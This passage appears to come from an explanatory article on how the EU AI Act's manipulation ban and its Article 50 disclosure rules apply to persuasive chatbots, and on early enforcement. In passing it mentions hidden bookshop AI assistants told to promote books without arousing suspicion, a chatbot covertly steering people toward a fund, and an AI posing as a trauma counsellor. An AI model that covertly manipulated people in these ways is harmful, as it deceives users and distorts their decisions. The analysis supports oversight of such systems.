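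Harm that is tiny for each person but affects millions is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. On a strict reading, a company that used a hidden shortcut to take an extra euro from each of ten million customers would gain €10 million without breaking the ban. Authorities might still count the cumulative effect, and the guidelines cite no court ruling that settles the question. It is also unclear whether the ban covers political influence, because a person who changes his mind about a tax has not obviously suffered any of the listed harms, even if enough such changes decide an election.

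The ban requires both a manipulative process and a harmful outcome, so it also excludes manipulation that benefits people. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban would not cover the chatbot that secretly promoted the better investment fund either.

Consumer law may be a better tool for cases like the bookshop. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead consumers to make purchasing decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it does not require significant harm. It covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not apply to a political campaign.

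### How could anyone prove a breach?

The Commission asks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted decision and the harm. An authority doesn't have to show how a particular person's mind worked, and the harm need not have happened yet. To judge what is likely, authorities can use existing scientific methods and any information about how the system affects people in real life. They would normally consider an average member of the affected group, but they can look at specific individuals if the manipulation was highly personalised.

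The guidelines borrow much of this from consumer law, where some rulings would help in a case about a hidden shortcut. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. So a company could not defend itself just by showing that every sentence its chatbot wrote was true. The court has also accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

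The main difficulty with an unknown shortcut is proving that the chatbot used a technique. A randomised comparison could show that the chatbot had changed people's choices, but the company could answer that it had just explained things well. Even if further tests traced the effect to the order of the options, a judge would have to decide whether that ordering was a manipulative technique or normal salesmanship.

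Documents could be easier to obtain than psychological evidence. The ban covers techniques that aim to distort behaviour as well as those that succeed. The concealed bookshop assistants were told to promote certain books without arousing suspicion, and an instruction like that would be useful evidence of an aim. Records of A/B tests might show that the company knew its chatbot was changing what customers bought. But if the system had learned the shortcut in training and nobody had told it to hide anything, there might be no instruction to find.

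The guidelines consider whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. A company might also argue that it could not have foreseen the effect of a weakness unknown to science. But if its records show customers running up debts after talking to its chatbot, it has a warning of harm, even if it doesn't know why they do it.

### What Article 50 requires

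Article 50 of the same law applies far more widely but requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Prompt Media's *Simpla menționare în termenii și condițiile de utilizare ai serviciului nu se* (2026), a Romanian summary of the rule, explains that the notice must be clear and appear by the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". The same article requires labels on deepfakes, realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI.

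A company doesn't have to give the notice when a reasonably well-informed and attentive person would find it obvious that they are talking to an AI. This exception might cover the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, because almost everyone in it already knew they were talking to an AI. The notice is more useful when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human, like the members of r/ChangeMyView who thought they were hearing from a trauma counsellor, or someone who answers a call from a cloned voice.

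Article 50 requires that people be told what a system is, but not what it is trying to do. The bookshop assistants could have complied by announcing that they were AI, then promoted the sponsored books as before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they used personal data to target people, to explain how. Their experiment supports such a rule for political chatbots, but the bookshop result is a reason to doubt that it would work as well for shopping.

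According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice. National authorities can also order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

### Enforcement so far

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Many countries were slow to prepare. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March the Commission's list of national contact points included only 8 of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

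The European Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities oversee most others. The AI Office would therefore oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually oversee a small bookshop's system built on another company's model. The AI Office also enforces separate rules that require makers of the most advanced models to address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation.

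The steps made public so far concern other matters. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they covered safety, security and outside evaluation, as well as copyright and training data. On 2 December, new bans took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. That day, the Commission also used a different law to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It isn't clear whether any authority has opened a case under Article 5(1)(a), so courts may not test the Commission's reading of that ban for some time.

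The European Commission has to review the list of banned practices in Article 5 every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), examined 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or were close enough to need checking. The Commission decided to keep watching scams, companion chatbots, and designs that trick people or get them hooked, but said there was too little practical experience to judge how well the bans work.

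That database relies mainly on news reports, so it can include only harm that somebody noticed. Complaints have the same limitation, because people can't report a chatbot's influence if they don't know about it. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint, and national ones can demand documents and evaluate systems themselves. To find influence that customers missed, the obvious place to start would be the companies' own records of how different versions of a chatbot changed people's choices.
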